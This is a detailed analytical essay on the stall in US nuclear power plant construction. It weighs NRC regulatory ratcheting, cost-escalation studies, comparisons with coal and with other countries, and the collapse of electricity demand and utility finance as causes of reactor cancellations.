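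The rule is evidence that the NRC could not tighten requirements indefinitely without weighing the costs. It is also a sign that the agency saw a problem with how it had handled backfits before. The AEC had adopted a weaker test in 1970, which required a backfit to provide substantial additional protection but did not require comparing that protection with the cost.

The rule came too late to provide much evidence about the stall, since most of the remaining projects were by then close to completion or already cancelled. It also covered only what the NRC formally required. If an inspector suggested an improvement, a utility that feared trouble for refusing might make the change without it ever going through the cost test.

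### Blame and the regulator's incentives

Critics still have to explain why an agency would keep adding rules that were no longer worthwhile. Their main answer is that a regulator gets the blame for accidents but not for plants that nobody builds. Some parts of this argument are stronger than others.

The NRC gets blamed when something goes wrong, and sometimes when the danger is small. In the mid-1990s, employees at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained that its owner was breaking the rules on refuelling. An NRC task force judged that the practice had little significance for safety, but *Time* magazine put the whistleblowers on its cover and suggested that the agency cared more about propping up the industry than protecting the public. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the NRC responded by strictly enforcing all its requirements. In 1997 its own inspector general criticised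 this strict enforcement for drawing attention to matters of little importance for safety.

Almost nobody blames the NRC for reactors that were never built. If a utility burns coal instead, the people who die from the pollution cannot know that a reactor might have saved them. Other agencies regulate coal and gas plants under different laws. Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that this asymmetry is a big part of why gas generation has more than tripled since 2000 while nuclear generation has stayed flat. The NRC's environmental reviews did compare proposed reactors with alternatives such as coal, but its main duty was to make reactors safe, and the harm from coal gave it no legal reason to accept a less safe reactor.

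The argument also assumes that no one pushes back effectively against excessive rules, and this is its weakest part. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin concluded that the NRC's practices were a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource". Utilities paid for the study, which was prepared for the industry's main trade group, so it is best read as the industry's case. The consultants found that the official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more. Of the plant employees they surveyed, 41 percent reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests.

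Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, conceded part of this. He said the agency had contributed to the rising cost of running plants and should look for places where it "may inadvertently cause more costs than justified by health and safety". When he opened a meeting with the industry about the study, he said the agency would use it to improve how it applied its policies "where warranted", according to the NRC's transcript. In 1995 the commissioners adopted a policy of using risk assessment more widely, partly to reduce unnecessary burdens on utilities. Congress also pressed for change, and in 2000 the NRC introduced a new system of oversight based on more objective measures of performance.

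So the industry had considerable influence, but it used it mainly on behalf of plants that were already running. Both the study and Selin's concession concerned those plants. With no new applicants, few companies had a direct interest in making construction permits easier to get.

Other critics thought the NRC was too lenient. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, accused the agency of favouring the industry and pointed to "high priority" safety issues that had remained open for nearly 20 years. In 1997 Congress's auditors faulted the NRC for failing to make plants correct safety problems. An agency that cared only about avoiding blame for accidents would presumably not have left such problems unresolved. The NRC seems to have sometimes been too strict about minor requirements and too slow on important ones.

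The way the NRC is funded may have added to the problem later. A 1990 budget law required the agency to recover about 100 percent of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some work on nuclear waste. Applicants pay for the hours staff spend on their case, so a slow review costs the applicant more and costs the agency little. Critics dislike this arrangement, and Longstreth and colleagues recommend funding the NRC mainly from general taxation. But Congress sets the agency's budget, so the NRC cannot simply increase it by working slowly. The law came too late to have caused the stall, though it may have deterred later applicants.

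### What the stricter rules gained

American reactors became much safer by the measures available. Since 1984 utilities have had to report events such as unplanned shutdowns and safety system failures to the NRC under uniform criteria. They filed about five reports a month for the average reactor in the mid-1980s, and have filed about one every three months since 2001. Comparing each reactor with its own record, Benson finds that reports for the typical reactor fell 97 percent between 1984 and 2020. The NRC revised the criteria substantially in January 2001, but most of the decline came before that.

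Plants also became more reliable. US reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to the Energy Information Administration. The industry's model-based estimates of the chance of core damage fell severalfold between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, but some of that decline may reflect better modelling. Walker and Wellock report that in the 1980s the true risk could have been ten times higher or lower than such estimates.

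It is hard to know how much of this improvement to credit to the NRC. The better training and maintenance it demanded after the accident probably helped. In 1985 the agency estimated that maintenance failures had caused more than 35 percent of the abnormal occurrences it had reported to Congress over the previous decade. But utilities had their own reasons to keep expensive plants running, especially once states opened electricity markets to competition. Benson finds about a sixth fewer reports from reactors that moved from traditional regulated utilities to competitive companies.

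Benson also tested whether stricter licensing made plants safer. He compared 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020, allowing for their age and size, the experience of their builders and the politics of their states. A reactor whose operating licence took 1 percent longer to obtain had about 0.4 percent fewer reported events. In 1971 a court ruling forced the AEC to do fuller environmental reviews. The average time to get an operating licence roughly quadrupled, from 21 months before the ruling to 82 months for applications made after it. If the relationship held across that whole range, the increase would correspond to about 42 percent fewer reported events.

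This evidence suggests that slow licensing improved safety somewhat, but Benson says he has not shown cause and effect. His measure of review time runs from application to licence, so it includes periods when the utility was still building the plant or had stopped because it was short of money. A long wait therefore does not always mean close scrutiny. Most of the reported events were minor and may be a poor guide to the risk of a serious accident. He also found no relationship between safety and either the time taken to issue a construction permit or the number of times a utility had to amend its safety reports. If ratcheting happened, these are two places where one might look for effort that did not improve safety. But the least safe designs may have received the most scrutiny, which would hide any benefit.

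### What the country gave up

The main harm from building fewer reactors may have been more deaths from air pollution. Cohen estimates that each coal plant built instead of a nuclear plant causes about a thousand early deaths. He attributes about 25 deaths a year to one coal plant's air pollution, which would come to a thousand over forty years. Cohen campaigned for nuclear power for decades, and cleaner coal plants would cause fewer deaths. But even if his estimate is several times too high, the harm from a coal plant would still be far greater than the expected harm from a reactor.

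Two climate scientists, Kharecha and Hansen (2013), estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have supplied the electricity. The figure measures the benefit of reactors that ran, including the American reactors that the NRC licensed after the accident. People often cite it as evidence of the harm done by overregulation, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many more reactors there would have been under different rules.

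*Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s* (2017) extrapolates the falling costs of the earliest reactors to 2015 and concludes that nuclear power could cost about a tenth of what it does now. This estimate is too speculative to be strong evidence. It assumes that early progress would have continued for another forty-five years and, according to the paper's own note, leaves out economic conditions, demand for electricity, politics and public opinion, all of which affected how many reactors utilities wanted.

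A credible estimate would depend on which reactors utilities would have finished under looser rules, and what they used instead. Zimmer's owners converted the plant to coal. A utility that cancelled a reactor because it did not need the electricity may not have replaced it, which would have caused hardly any extra pollution. Replacing a reactor with gas causes roughly a tenth as many deaths from air pollution as replacing it with coal. The estimate would also have to subtract the harm from any accidents that looser rules allowed, including the damage that another Three Mile Island would have done to the nuclear industry.

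## How much of the cost rise came from regulation

Regulatory ratcheting can explain the stall only if it accounts for a large share of the rise in reactor costs. Several studies have tried to estimate that share. Nobody has a good direct measure of how much regulation each plant faced, so the estimates depend heavily on the proxy each study uses.

### The size of the rise

The most detailed US figures come from the Energy Information Administration's 1986 statistical study, *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*. The agency took the spending that utilities reported during construction, removed interest, and restated the rest in 1982 prices. Differences in the resulting overnight costs therefore reflect differences in the labour, materials, equipment and land used for each plant. The table covers 75 reactors that were running or due to start by the end of 1986, with costs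 in 1982 dollars per kilowatt. The expected figures are the utilities' own estimates when construction began.

| Construction began | Reactors | Expected overnight cost | Actual overnight cost | Expected months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
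| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

Overnight cost nearly quadrupled between the reactors begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75, and construction time rose from about seven and a half years to eleven. The improvement in the last row is probably not real, because the sample includes a reactor begun in 1977 only if its owner expected to have it running within ten years, which leaves out the slowest projects. The last two rows also include eight unfinished reactors, for which the agency used the utilities' latest estimates.

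Some of the rise came before Three Mile Island. Reactors begun in 1968–69 took about nine years to build on average, so a typical one was running before the accident. The group still cost 70 percent more than the reactors begun two years earlier, though a few late finishers, such as Diablo Canyon 1, pull that average up. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* attributes the rise in American costs to what happened after the accident to the reactors then under construction. Those reactors did become the most expensive, but costs were already rising before the accident.

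With financing included, the real cost rose from about $700 to $3,100 per kilowatt. Overnight cost accounts for about three quarters of that increase. The rest came from interest and from construction prices that rose faster than general inflation. Inflation exceeded interest rates in several years of the 1970s, which limited the contribution of interest. The main question is therefore why each plant took so much more labour and material.

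### Comparisons with inflation and with coal

The simplest method is to subtract general inflation and count the rest as the effect of regulation. Cohen did roughly this in 1990, when he concluded from a 4.5-fold rise in real costs that regulatory ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant. He attributed much of this to "regulatory turbulence", meaning requirements that kept changing during construction. His account of how a new rule disrupts a building site is convincing, but his estimate also includes the effects of bad management, more complicated designs and falling construction productivity.

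Coal plants are a better baseline. Utilities built them in the same years, at the same interest rates and similar wages, but didn't need an NRC licence for them. Komanoff made this comparison in his 1981 book, *Power Plant Cost Escalation*. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a nuclear plant cost only slightly more to build than a coal plant at the start of the 1970s and over 1.5 times as much by the end of the decade, even though the later coal plants had expensive pollution controls. For plants finished in the 1980s, the ratio was averaging between 2.0 and 2.5. Nuclear fuel is cheaper than coal, so a reactor could still compete at a ratio of 1.2 to 1.4, but not at 2.

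Komanoff also looked for predictors of cost among 46 reactors and chose the total capacity of the nuclear industry. He reasoned that as reactors multiplied, regulators had to make each one safer to keep the total risk from growing, and that more operating experience exposed more defects to correct. On this view, the industry's own expansion drove the rules, and some of the tightening was justified. But the industry grew every year, so its size predicts almost anything else that rose over the same period. According to Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, he also estimated that costs fell by 7 percent each time an architect-engineer, the firm that designs most of the plant outside the reactor system, doubled the number of plants it had built.

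*Power Plant Economy of Scale and Cost Trends* (Fisher, Paik and Schriver, 1986) compared 89 nuclear units with 108 coal units using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For each year later that construction started, real costs including interest were 9.3 percent higher at nuclear units and 4 percent higher at coal units. Nuclear units finished after the Three Mile Island accident cost another 33 percent more. Over ten years, the nuclear trend and the 33 percent increase together multiply the cost by about 3.2, while the coal trend multiplies it by about 1.5. If nuclear costs had followed the coal trend, nearly four fifths of their increase would not have happened.

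The four fifths is closer to a ceiling on the NRC's share than an estimate of it, because it includes everything specific to reactors, such as their complexity and their builders' inexperience. It is not a strict ceiling, because environmental rules caused part of the rise in coal costs and may have done the same at nuclear plants. The 33 percent also reflects more than the accident. Reactors still unfinished in March 1979 were slower projects than those begun in the same year and finished by then, and slow projects cost more for many reasons.

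### What a regression can separate

The Energy Information Administration ran its own regression on 67 of the reactors. In simplified form, the equation was:

ln(cost per kilowatt) = a + b × ln(size) + c × (start date) + d × ln(construction time) + other factors

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a, b, c and d are the numbers the regression estimates. The other factors included the region, the cooling system, the builder's experience and whether the utility managed construction itself. The equation accounted for 83 percent of the variation in overnight cost.

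Other things being equal, a reactor begun a year later cost about 9 percent more, and one that took 1 percent longer to build cost 1.2 percent more. At these rates, the eight-year difference in start dates in the table multiplies the cost by about 2.0, and the increase in construction time from 91 to 132 months by about 1.6. Together they account for a 3.1-fold increase in cost, compared with the actual 3.8-fold.

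Neither the start date nor construction time measures regulation. The agency tried two substitutes that earlier researchers had used, a weighted count of regulations and the industry's total capacity, but neither predicted costs better than the date did. Regulations and the industry's experience both accumulated year after year. Costs would rise about 9 percent a year if new rules added 12 percent and experience saved 3 percent, but also if new rules added 5 percent and declining productivity added 4 percent. A regression cannot distinguish these cases when all the causes move together, however many reactors it includes.

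Longer construction times are also hard to attribute to regulation. Rule changes can lengthen a project, but so can disorganised managers or a utility that deliberately slows the work, and idle or demoralised workers are less productive whatever the cause. The agency said it could not separate the effects of regulation from those of management. Fisher and colleagues add that the same problems can both raise costs and lengthen construction, so treating construction time as a cause of cost can give misleading results.

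Utilities moved to larger reactors expecting economies of scale. A reactor 1 percent larger cost about 0.6 percent less per kilowatt if it took the same time to build. But larger reactors took longer, by about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of size, and the extra time more than cancelled the saving. It is unclear how much of the extra time came from complexity and how much from closer regulatory scrutiny.

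The costs of individual plants offer a separate test of how much management mattered. Nine reactors received full-power licences in 1985. By the agency's figures, their overnight costs ranged from $1,361 per kilowatt at Catawba 1 in South Carolina to $3,291 at River Bend in Louisiana. Regulation alone cannot explain that 2.4-fold difference. Duke Power built Catawba itself, and in the regression, utilities that managed their own construction built reactors for about 35 percent less, though they may simply have been more capable companies. Catawba 1 could also share some costs with a second reactor on the site. River Bend had no second reactor to share costs with, although its owner built it unusually quickly.

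### Breaking the cost into parts

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the overnight costs of 107 US reactors and found that the average cost rose by a factor of about 2.15 each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers usually expect costs to fall with experience, and one international guideline assumes a 6 percent drop with each doubling once a design is established. The paper also compared plants within each of the four standard designs that utilities had built most. In three of the designs, the first plant built was the cheapest, and in the fourth it was among the cheapest.

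This is strong evidence against the idea that repetition alone makes reactors cheaper, but it is weak evidence about the effect of regulation. Later plants of a design were built under more rules. They were also not true copies, because much of the plant outside the reactor system differed from site to site.

The researchers then broke down the cost of one type of plant, built around a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops. The Department of Energy had kept a database of what such a plant would cost, based on the industry's experience and divided into 61 accounts. The share of the increase due to any one account is:

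Share = (account's cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976) ÷ (plant's cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976)

Direct costs are the materials, equipment and labour for physical parts of the plant. Indirect costs, which made up 72 percent of the increase, support that work and include engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings. Most of these were "soft" costs, meaning they were not tied to hardware, so the researchers conclude that soft costs contributed over half of the increase, even though the reactor design stayed the same. The calculation does not show why these costs grew.

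To get closer to causes, they modelled the containment building in more detail. They divided it into foundation, shell and dome, and calculated the cost of each material per watt of the plant's capacity:

Cost per watt = (V ÷ Q) × (f × p + w ÷ v)

V is the volume of the structure, Q is the plant's output, f is the fraction of the volume that the material fills, and p is the material's price. The last term is labour, where w is the hourly wage and v is the volume workers install per hour. When several of these change at once, the method divides the cost increase among them in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which each change multiplies cost. For example, if wages rise by 20 percent and workers install half as much per hour, labour cost rises by a factor of 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.18 and that of 2 is 0.69, so the method attributes 79 percent of the increase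 to lower productivity and 21 percent to higher wages.

The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Up to 1987, the design did not change, and the cost rose mainly because work slowed. Workers installed about 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. Productivity was falling across American construction, but it fell five to six times as fast at nuclear sites, and dropped particularly steeply between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests that the response to Three Mile Island contributed.

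About 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, when the main cause was a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000. It relies on natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency, which requires a free-standing steel shell five times as thick as before. Westinghouse wanted a design that was simpler and easier to build as well as safer, so regulation was not the only reason for the thicker steel.

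Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety-related interference with on-site work, such as supervision and quality checks by NRC staff. They attribute another 30 percent to research and development, and the remaining 40 percent or so to "worsening despite doing", a category for problems like poor morale and missing materials.

The 30 percent figure is much less certain than people suggest when they cite it as regulation's share. The records show that work slowed down, but the researchers used engineering judgement to divide the slowdown among the three categories. They assigned some of it to research and development because companies had to create quality assurance programmes to meet the NRC's documentation requirements. Many people would count that as regulation, which would make the share higher. The share for the whole plant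 could also be lower, because the containment is the largest safety structure and inspectors probably interfered more there than in the turbine hall. The containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987, so it provides limited evidence about the rest of the plant.

### Whether soft costs come from regulation

Defenders of the ratcheting explanation have a good reply to the finding about soft costs. Supervision, rework and paperwork may be exactly the costs that regulation would produce, and if so, the 72 percent figure for soft costs supports their case.

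The database's compilers largely agreed. In their last update, in 1988, they listed the spread of safety regulations, codes and standards among the causes of the cost increase, along with owners' and designers' hasty reactions to them. They also listed rework, designs that kept changing to meet new requirements, inflexible quality assurance and managers' preoccupation with inspections. Forsyth and colleagues quote the database's attribution of most of the increase to "meeting accountability type requirements".

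Some items on the list were not the NRC's responsibility. The compilers also blamed utilities for allowing too little time between engineering and construction, and mentioned prudence reviews, in which state utility commissions examine whether a company spent money sensibly. The "accountability" activities included project control and testing, some of which any careful builder would do anyway. Workers also lost much of their time to missing materials and tools, a problem that Eash-Gates and colleagues consider largely independent of safety requirements.

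The same database allows a fairer test because it has two versions of a 1,144-megawatt plant entering service in 1987. One represents a small group of well-built plants and the other represents the industry median. The better plant had an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and took 72 months to build. The median plant cost $2.53 billion, or 74 percent more, and took 98 months. If the rules alone determined soft costs, the two plants should have cost about the same.

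Forsyth and colleagues modelled who was responsible for this gap, which came to $1.31 billion including interest. They attribute 41 percent of it to design and management, 26 percent to construction subcontractors, 22 percent to the regulator and 11 percent to equipment suppliers. The regulator's share of the 26-month delay was 13 percent. These figures come from a stylised scenario, and some of the inputs are rough. The assumed loss of productivity comes from Vogtle, a much later project in Georgia, and the interest rate of 4 percent is far below the rates of the 1980s. The model assigns the regulator all rework due to incomplete designs, calculated as the rework left after subtracting the designers' and subcontractors' shares. If the subcontractors were only averagely competent, their share of the gap would rise to 38 percent, leaving less to attribute to the regulator.

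More importantly, the 22 percent doesn't measure regulation's share of the historical rise, because the well-built plant also had to meet the rules of the 1980s. The comparison therefore leaves out any costs those rules added to every plant.

There may also be no single correct way to divide the blame. Suppose a new rule costs $20 million at a plant with finished drawings and $100 million at a plant whose builder is still designing during construction. The extra $80 million would have been avoided without the rule or with better preparation, so one study could reasonably attribute it to the NRC and another to the builder. This may partly explain why Cohen disagrees with Forsyth and colleagues.

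### Costs in other countries

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They conclude that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". If costs had risen everywhere, American regulation would be a less likely cause of the American increase.

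In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2017), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler advise serious students of the subject to look elsewhere. They object that overnight costs leave out interest, that the data include misleading figures for early experimental and demonstration reactors, and that the study ignores problems with the French data. The first objection is important when asking what electricity from these reactors cost, but it matters less here because most of the real increase in the United States was in overnight cost. The second is more damaging, because small experimental reactors are expensive for their output, and starting a series with them can make later costs look flat or falling.

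South Korea appears to be the only one of these countries where costs declined steadily, but the Institute for Progress notes that the figures come from the utility and have had no independent audit. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that independently verified costs are largely missing for China and Japan too.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compiled Chinese construction costs from public sources in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* Between the 1960s and the 2000s, overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and have remained largely stable since. Chinese builders typically take five or six years to build a reactor, about half as long as French and American builders.

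The French increase matters because it happened without the NRC. Liu and colleagues attribute it to France's move from a proven American design to larger, more complex reactors of its own. The increase was probably bigger than "at least twofold" suggests, so the contrast with the United States is weaker than it first appears. Liu and colleagues explained in a later note that they had used a lower bound of $4 per watt for recent French construction, whereas France's Court of Auditors put the figure above $10 in 2025.

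China's experience suggests that strict safety rules need not make reactors steadily more expensive. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, China adopted advanced safety features faster, and costs stayed roughly level. Liu and colleagues credit stable regulation for part of this, which fits the argument that changing the rules during construction does more harm than strict rules. But they consider domestic manufacturing the main reason costs fell, since some Chinese components cost half as much as imported ones. China's state-owned companies also had cheap loans, stable electricity prices and a growing market. An American utility in 1980 had none of these, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation.

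### The range the evidence allows

For the United States up to the late 1980s, the evidence is compatible with regulation causing anywhere from about 30 to about 80 percent of the real increase in nuclear construction costs. The low figure comes from the containment estimate, which covers only one building and includes only direct interference. The high figure is based on the assumption that regulation caused all the differences between nuclear and coal plants. Cohen's figure, which attributes almost all of the increase to regulation, is too high, because coal plants also became more expensive. None of the studies gives a good reason to prefer a particular number between 30 and 80 percent.

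Whether reactors could have competed with coal depends on where in this range the true share lies. By the 1980s a nuclear plant cost about 2.25 times as much to build as a coal plant, taking the middle of the reported range. The increase since the late 1960s made up about 73 percent of a reactor's overnight cost. If regulation caused 30 percent of that increase, removing its effect would have lowered the ratio only to about 1.75, and coal would still have been cheaper. If it caused 80 percent, the ratio would have fallen to about 0.9, and nuclear power would have been clearly cheaper. Reactors would have broken even with coal if regulation caused roughly half to two thirds of the increase. This rough calculation combines figures from different samples and assumes that the utility needed a new plant of some kind.

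## The collapse of electricity demand and utility finance

The main alternative to the regulatory explanation is that utilities had ordered reactors for demand that never arrived, and then could not afford to finish them. Growth in electricity use slowed after the 1973 oil shock, so many utilities did not need a new plant and had no choice to make between nuclear and coal. Interest rates also rose, and utilities were spending cash on half-built plants faster than they could raise it. They therefore cancelled the plants they could do without and stopped ordering new ones.

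### Planning for 7 percent growth

Until the early 1970s utilities expected demand to grow by about 7 percent a year or more, which doubles it in roughly ten years. A reactor took most of a decade to license and build, so a utility had to order for the demand it expected ten years later. If peak demand starts at P and grows at an annual rate g, then:

Peak demand after t years = P × (1 + g)^t

The table applies this to a hypothetical utility with a peak of 10,000 megawatts.

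| Annual growth | Peak after ten years (MW) | Increase (MW) | Years until the peak reaches 19,670 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 19,670 | 9,670 | 10 |
| 3% | 13,440 | 3,440 | 23 |
| 2% | 12,190 | 2,190 | 34 |

If the utility plans for 7 percent annual growth and gets 3 percent, after ten years it has planned about 6,200 megawatts more than it needs, or six large reactors. At 2 percent growth the surplus is about 7,500 megawatts. Utilities also keep spare capacity for breakdowns, and a 20 percent reserve raises the two surpluses to about 7,500 and 9,000 megawatts. The utility will eventually need the plants, but not for another 13 to 24 years, and few companies would keep a half-built reactor in storage that long.

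Forecasts came down in stages. The table shows the growth in summer peak demand that utilities' regional councils expected, as compiled in the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The last column is a simple average of the nine regions.

| Year of forecast | Period covered | Lowest region | Highest region | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1973–78 | 7.7% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
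| 1975 | 1976–85 | 4.6% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| 1978 | 1979–88 | 3.3% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| 1981 | 1982–91 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

About two thirds of the fall in the average had occurred by 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 had raised the price of fuel, and therefore of electricity, and the economy had slowed. But utilities took years to accept that the change would last. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that their regulators had little capacity to check their projections. It warned that the plants utilities were planning could tie up as much as $333 billion through 1989.

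The federal government's forecasts were no more accurate. In 1972 the AEC predicted that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. It had 99 in 1994, according to Gielecki and Hewlett in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. Total electricity generation would have doubled by about 1983 at 7 percent annual growth, but it didn't double until about 2000. The 2000 date comes from dividing nuclear output by its share of all generation, using figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

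### Reactor orders before the accident

Utilities ordered reactors in two waves, and the manufacturers started the first by selling complete plants at fixed prices. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, describe how General Electric agreed in 1963 to build Oyster Creek in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, which made it cheaper than a coal plant there. By mid-1966, manufacturers had sold 13 plants on such terms, for far less than the plants cost to build. Many utilities therefore underestimated the cost of a reactor when they entered the market. The second wave peaked in 1973.

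The table gives the Energy Information Administration's count of orders and cancellations.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |

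Other counts differ by a few reactors in some years but show the same collapse. Utilities ordered about 34 reactors a year from 1971 to 1973 and about three a year from 1975 to 1978, so roughly nine tenths of the fall to zero happened before the accident. From 1975 to 1978 utilities cancelled 37 reactors and ordered 13.

People noticed this at the time. By the end of September 1974, less than a year after the embargo began, utilities had postponed 70 reactors already on order, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. In January 1978 Montgomery and Quirk described the industry's history as "rags-to-riches-to-rags". They left open whether the slump was permanent, because orders had also dipped in 1969 and then recovered.

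Utilities finished none of the 41 reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978, as is commonly claimed. Gielecki and Hewlett reported in 1994 that none had been built. The only reactors from pre-1979 orders finished since then are Watts Bar 1, in 1996, and Watts Bar 2, both in Tennessee and both ordered by 1970. Of the 218 orders placed before 1974, 83 failed, or 38 percent. Utilities had spent least on the newest orders, so these were the cheapest to give up. But those reactors would also have faced the most new rules, so the pattern does not rule out a regulatory cause.

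The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own list of cancelled projects also shows that utilities were cancelling reactors before 1979. The list covers only reactors whose owners had applied for a licence, so it is shorter than the list of cancelled orders. It includes 93 reactors from the era of two-step licensing, of which utilities cancelled 28 before 1979: six in 1974, six in 1975, one in 1976, seven in 1977 and eight in 1978.

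### Why utilities could not pay

Lower demand was a good reason to postpone a reactor, but a utility short of money could be better off canceling it. A postponed plant still needs maintenance and earns nothing. A utility that cancels can stop spending and ask its state commission to let it start recovering what it has already spent.

The Energy Information Administration's figures for investor-owned utilities, which produced about three quarters of the country's electricity, show how badly their finances deteriorated.

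| Measure | 1965 | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate on new A-rated utility bonds | 4.7% | 9.2% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Income as a multiple of bond interest | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Companies with bonds rated above Baa | 89% | 78% | 50% | 37% |
| Share price as a multiple of book value | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The second row matters because the terms of existing bonds generally barred a utility from issuing more unless its income was at least about twice its interest payments. Take a utility that pays $100 million a year in interest. At the average 1965 ratio of income to interest, its income is $550 million, so it can take on another $175 million of annual interest, enough to borrow about $3.7 billion at that year's rate. At the 1980 ratio and interest rate, it can borrow only about $220 million. This ignores any extra income, but the difference is large enough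 that a utility in 1980 could easily run out of credit partway through building a reactor.

Selling shares did not help much. At a share price of 0.7 times book value, investors paid 70 cents for each dollar of assets, so new shares reduced the value of the old ones. Utilities also had less cash coming in than their profits suggested. Of the $10.7 billion in net income they reported in 1980, $4.4 billion was a noncash accounting allowance for money tied up in unfinished plants.

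High interest rates explain less about the mid-1970s than the table suggests, because inflation kept borrowing cheap in real terms. Utilities' main problem was a shortage of cash. They had to pay the full interest each year, but state commissions were often slow to approve higher prices, and utilities usually could not charge customers for a plant until it was running. Real interest rates rose sharply only in the early 1980s, when inflation fell faster than bond rates.

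Weak demand could evidently stop a reactor even when its owner had money and the NRC's approval. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, had no trouble borrowing and held construction permits for two reactors at Hartsville and two at Phipps Bend. In August 1982 it cancelled all four after spending about $1.9 billion on them, and gave lower expected demand as a reason.

### What utilities gave as their reasons

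The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for all 100 reactor cancellations by utilities between 1972 and 1982. It used state commissions' rulings on expensive cancellations, where these existed, and asked the utilities about the rest. Most cancellations had more than one reason. Lower demand forecasts contributed to 52, financing problems to 44, and changing or uncertain regulation to 38. In 18 cases the reactor had lost its cost advantage over other plants, and in six a state had refused to certify it.

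Financing was the only reason in five cases, and loss of cost advantage was the only reason in another five. Regulation was never the only reason. The agency concluded that the three most significant causes were lower demand forecasts, financing problems and lost cost advantage. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a broader study of power plants, also listed slower demand growth and difficulty raising money, along with a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and construction problems.

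These figures do not measure how much each cause mattered. A utility that wanted to avoid blame could point to demand, which almost everyone had overestimated, or to the NRC. The stated reasons could also depend on who reported them. According to Power Magazine, Georgia Power attributed its 1974 cancellation of Vogtle 3 and 4 to citizen opposition and regulatory changes, while critics blamed the company's management. The federal study lists lower demand and financing among the reasons.

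The reasons also overlap. Stricter rules could make a reactor more expensive, using up the utility's credit and erasing the reactor's advantage over coal. The utility might then report a financing problem that regulation had helped to cause, so the 38 cases probably understate how often regulation contributed. But regulation is not among the reasons given for 62 of the 100 cancellations, which would be surprising if the NRC had been the dominant cause.

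### Coal plants as a control

If weak demand and a shortage of money were enough to stop construction, utilities should also have cancelled coal plants, which needed no NRC licence.

Utilities also cancelled coal plants, but much less often. Between 1972 and 1982 they cancelled 39 fossil-fuel units totaling about 23,000 megawatts, and 100 reactors totaling about 110,000 megawatts. The fossil figure includes oil and gas units, so the number of coal plants was 39 at most. It also doesn't show what share of orders was cancelled. Coal plants took less time to plan and build, so utilities did not have to commit to them as far ahead and may have had fewer surplus orders to cancel.

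The fossil cancellations show that the slump reached well beyond nuclear power. But demand and finance alone do not explain why nuclear plants accounted for more than four fifths of the cancelled capacity. To explain why reactors were more vulnerable, the Energy Information Administration points to their longer construction times, costs 30 to 100 percent higher than those of coal plants, and greater uncertainty about the final cost. Regulation contributed to all three, though so did the size and complexity of the plants.

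Some utilities also still needed electricity when they lost a reactor. Wisconsin's commission refused to certify Tyrone 1 in 1979, and two of its three members cited weak demand. In the same decision, they ordered a study of a coal plant at the site, about as large as the main owner's share of the reactor. A coal plant of that size would have made little sense if demand had been the real objection.

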